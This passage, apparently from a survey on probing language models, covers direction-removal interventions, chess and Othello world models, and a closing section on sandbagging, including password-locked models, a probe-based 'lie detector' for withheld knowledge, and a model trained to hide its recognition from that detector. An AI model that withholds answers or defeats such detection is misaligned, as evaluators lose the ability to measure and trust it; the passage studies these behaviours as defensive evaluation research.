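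An intervention also doesn't show whether the model normally needs the direction it changes. In the test with one country per question, Qwen still preferred the right continent in all 96 cases after researchers removed the direction at layer 32. Reversing the direction changed the preferred answer in 15 cases, and replacing the whole hidden state with the one for the other country changed it in all 96. The model may carry the same information in other directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction doesn't test whether the information is necessary. After the removal, an evaluator can train a new probe to check whether the information is still there.

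### Boards inside models that learn from games

Researchers used board games early on to test whether a model works out a state that its input never shows. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) reviews this work. In 2022, Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on chess moves and used probes to look for the board. In 2023, Li and colleagues, and then Nanda and colleagues, found representations matching the board in models trained on moves from Othello, a game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. In 2024, Karvonen reported that chess models also seemed to represent the players' skill.

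These results show that a model can form a representation of the board without being shown one, but not that the representation is accurate in every position. Vafa and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model can predict moves well even when its representation of the world is inconsistent.

Accuracy on single squares can also make a probe look better than it is. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3, a probe that always reported the starting position would still get 58 of the 64 squares right. Walker and Lyons therefore count a prediction as correct only if it gets every square and everything else in the FEN line right.

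They trained models on 10 million real games to output this full state after every move, which removes the need for a separate probe, and tested them on real games and on games of random legal moves. Models with about 18 million parameters already did so well on real games that the test hardly separated them, but differences still showed up on random games of the same lengths at about 43 million parameters. A model may learn which positions are common without learning exactly how each move changes the board. But these small models learned only from chess games, so a general language model may handle the same moves quite differently.

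### Knowledge a model withholds

A model may also score badly because it withholds answers it knows. Researchers call this sandbagging, and some train models to do it to test ways of detecting it. Some of these models answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password. If one of an evaluator's formats happened to contain the password and another didn't, the gap in scores would look like a very large format effect.

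Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a method in which police show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and look for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto gives the model a question with its answer options and takes the hidden state at the end of each option. For questions that the model answers correctly when given no reason to hide anything, Dingeto subtracts the average state of the wrong options from the state of the right one, then averages these differences to get a direction. On a new question, the option whose state lies furthest along this direction counts as the one the model "recognises".

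When prompts told eight models to give wrong answers, the method found the right option on 70% to 87% of the questions the models knew. On questions they didn't know, it found the right option 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. For a version of Gemma 2 9B that another team had locked with a password, the method's success rate was 93%. After the same base model went through a procedure meant to remove knowledge, the rate fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never known.

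Dingeto also tested whether the model used this direction. Adding it to the hidden states of a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The direction can therefore influence the answer, though Dingeto doesn't claim that it is necessary.

The method can show whether a model has the relevant knowledge, but not why it answers wrongly. In the logic test, Qwen3 0.6B represented the right verdict but answered wrongly half the time, and a bad threshold was enough to explain that. A score far below chance doesn't prove that a model is avoiding the right answer either, because the choice of label letters alone nearly reversed the 4B model's scores. An evaluator can check for such causes by changing the labels, fitting a threshold and adding worked examples. If the model still answers wrongly when it represents the right answer, withholding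 becomes a more plausible explanation.

The method also depends on showing the model possible answers, so it tests recognition more directly than recall. A low reading doesn't show whether training removed the knowledge or the model never had it, and some knowledge that seemed removed returns after light retraining. A model can also learn to defeat the test. Dingeto trained one to hide its recognition of the right option, and its readings fell to the level of questions it didn't know the answer to, even though it could still answer when given its trigger.
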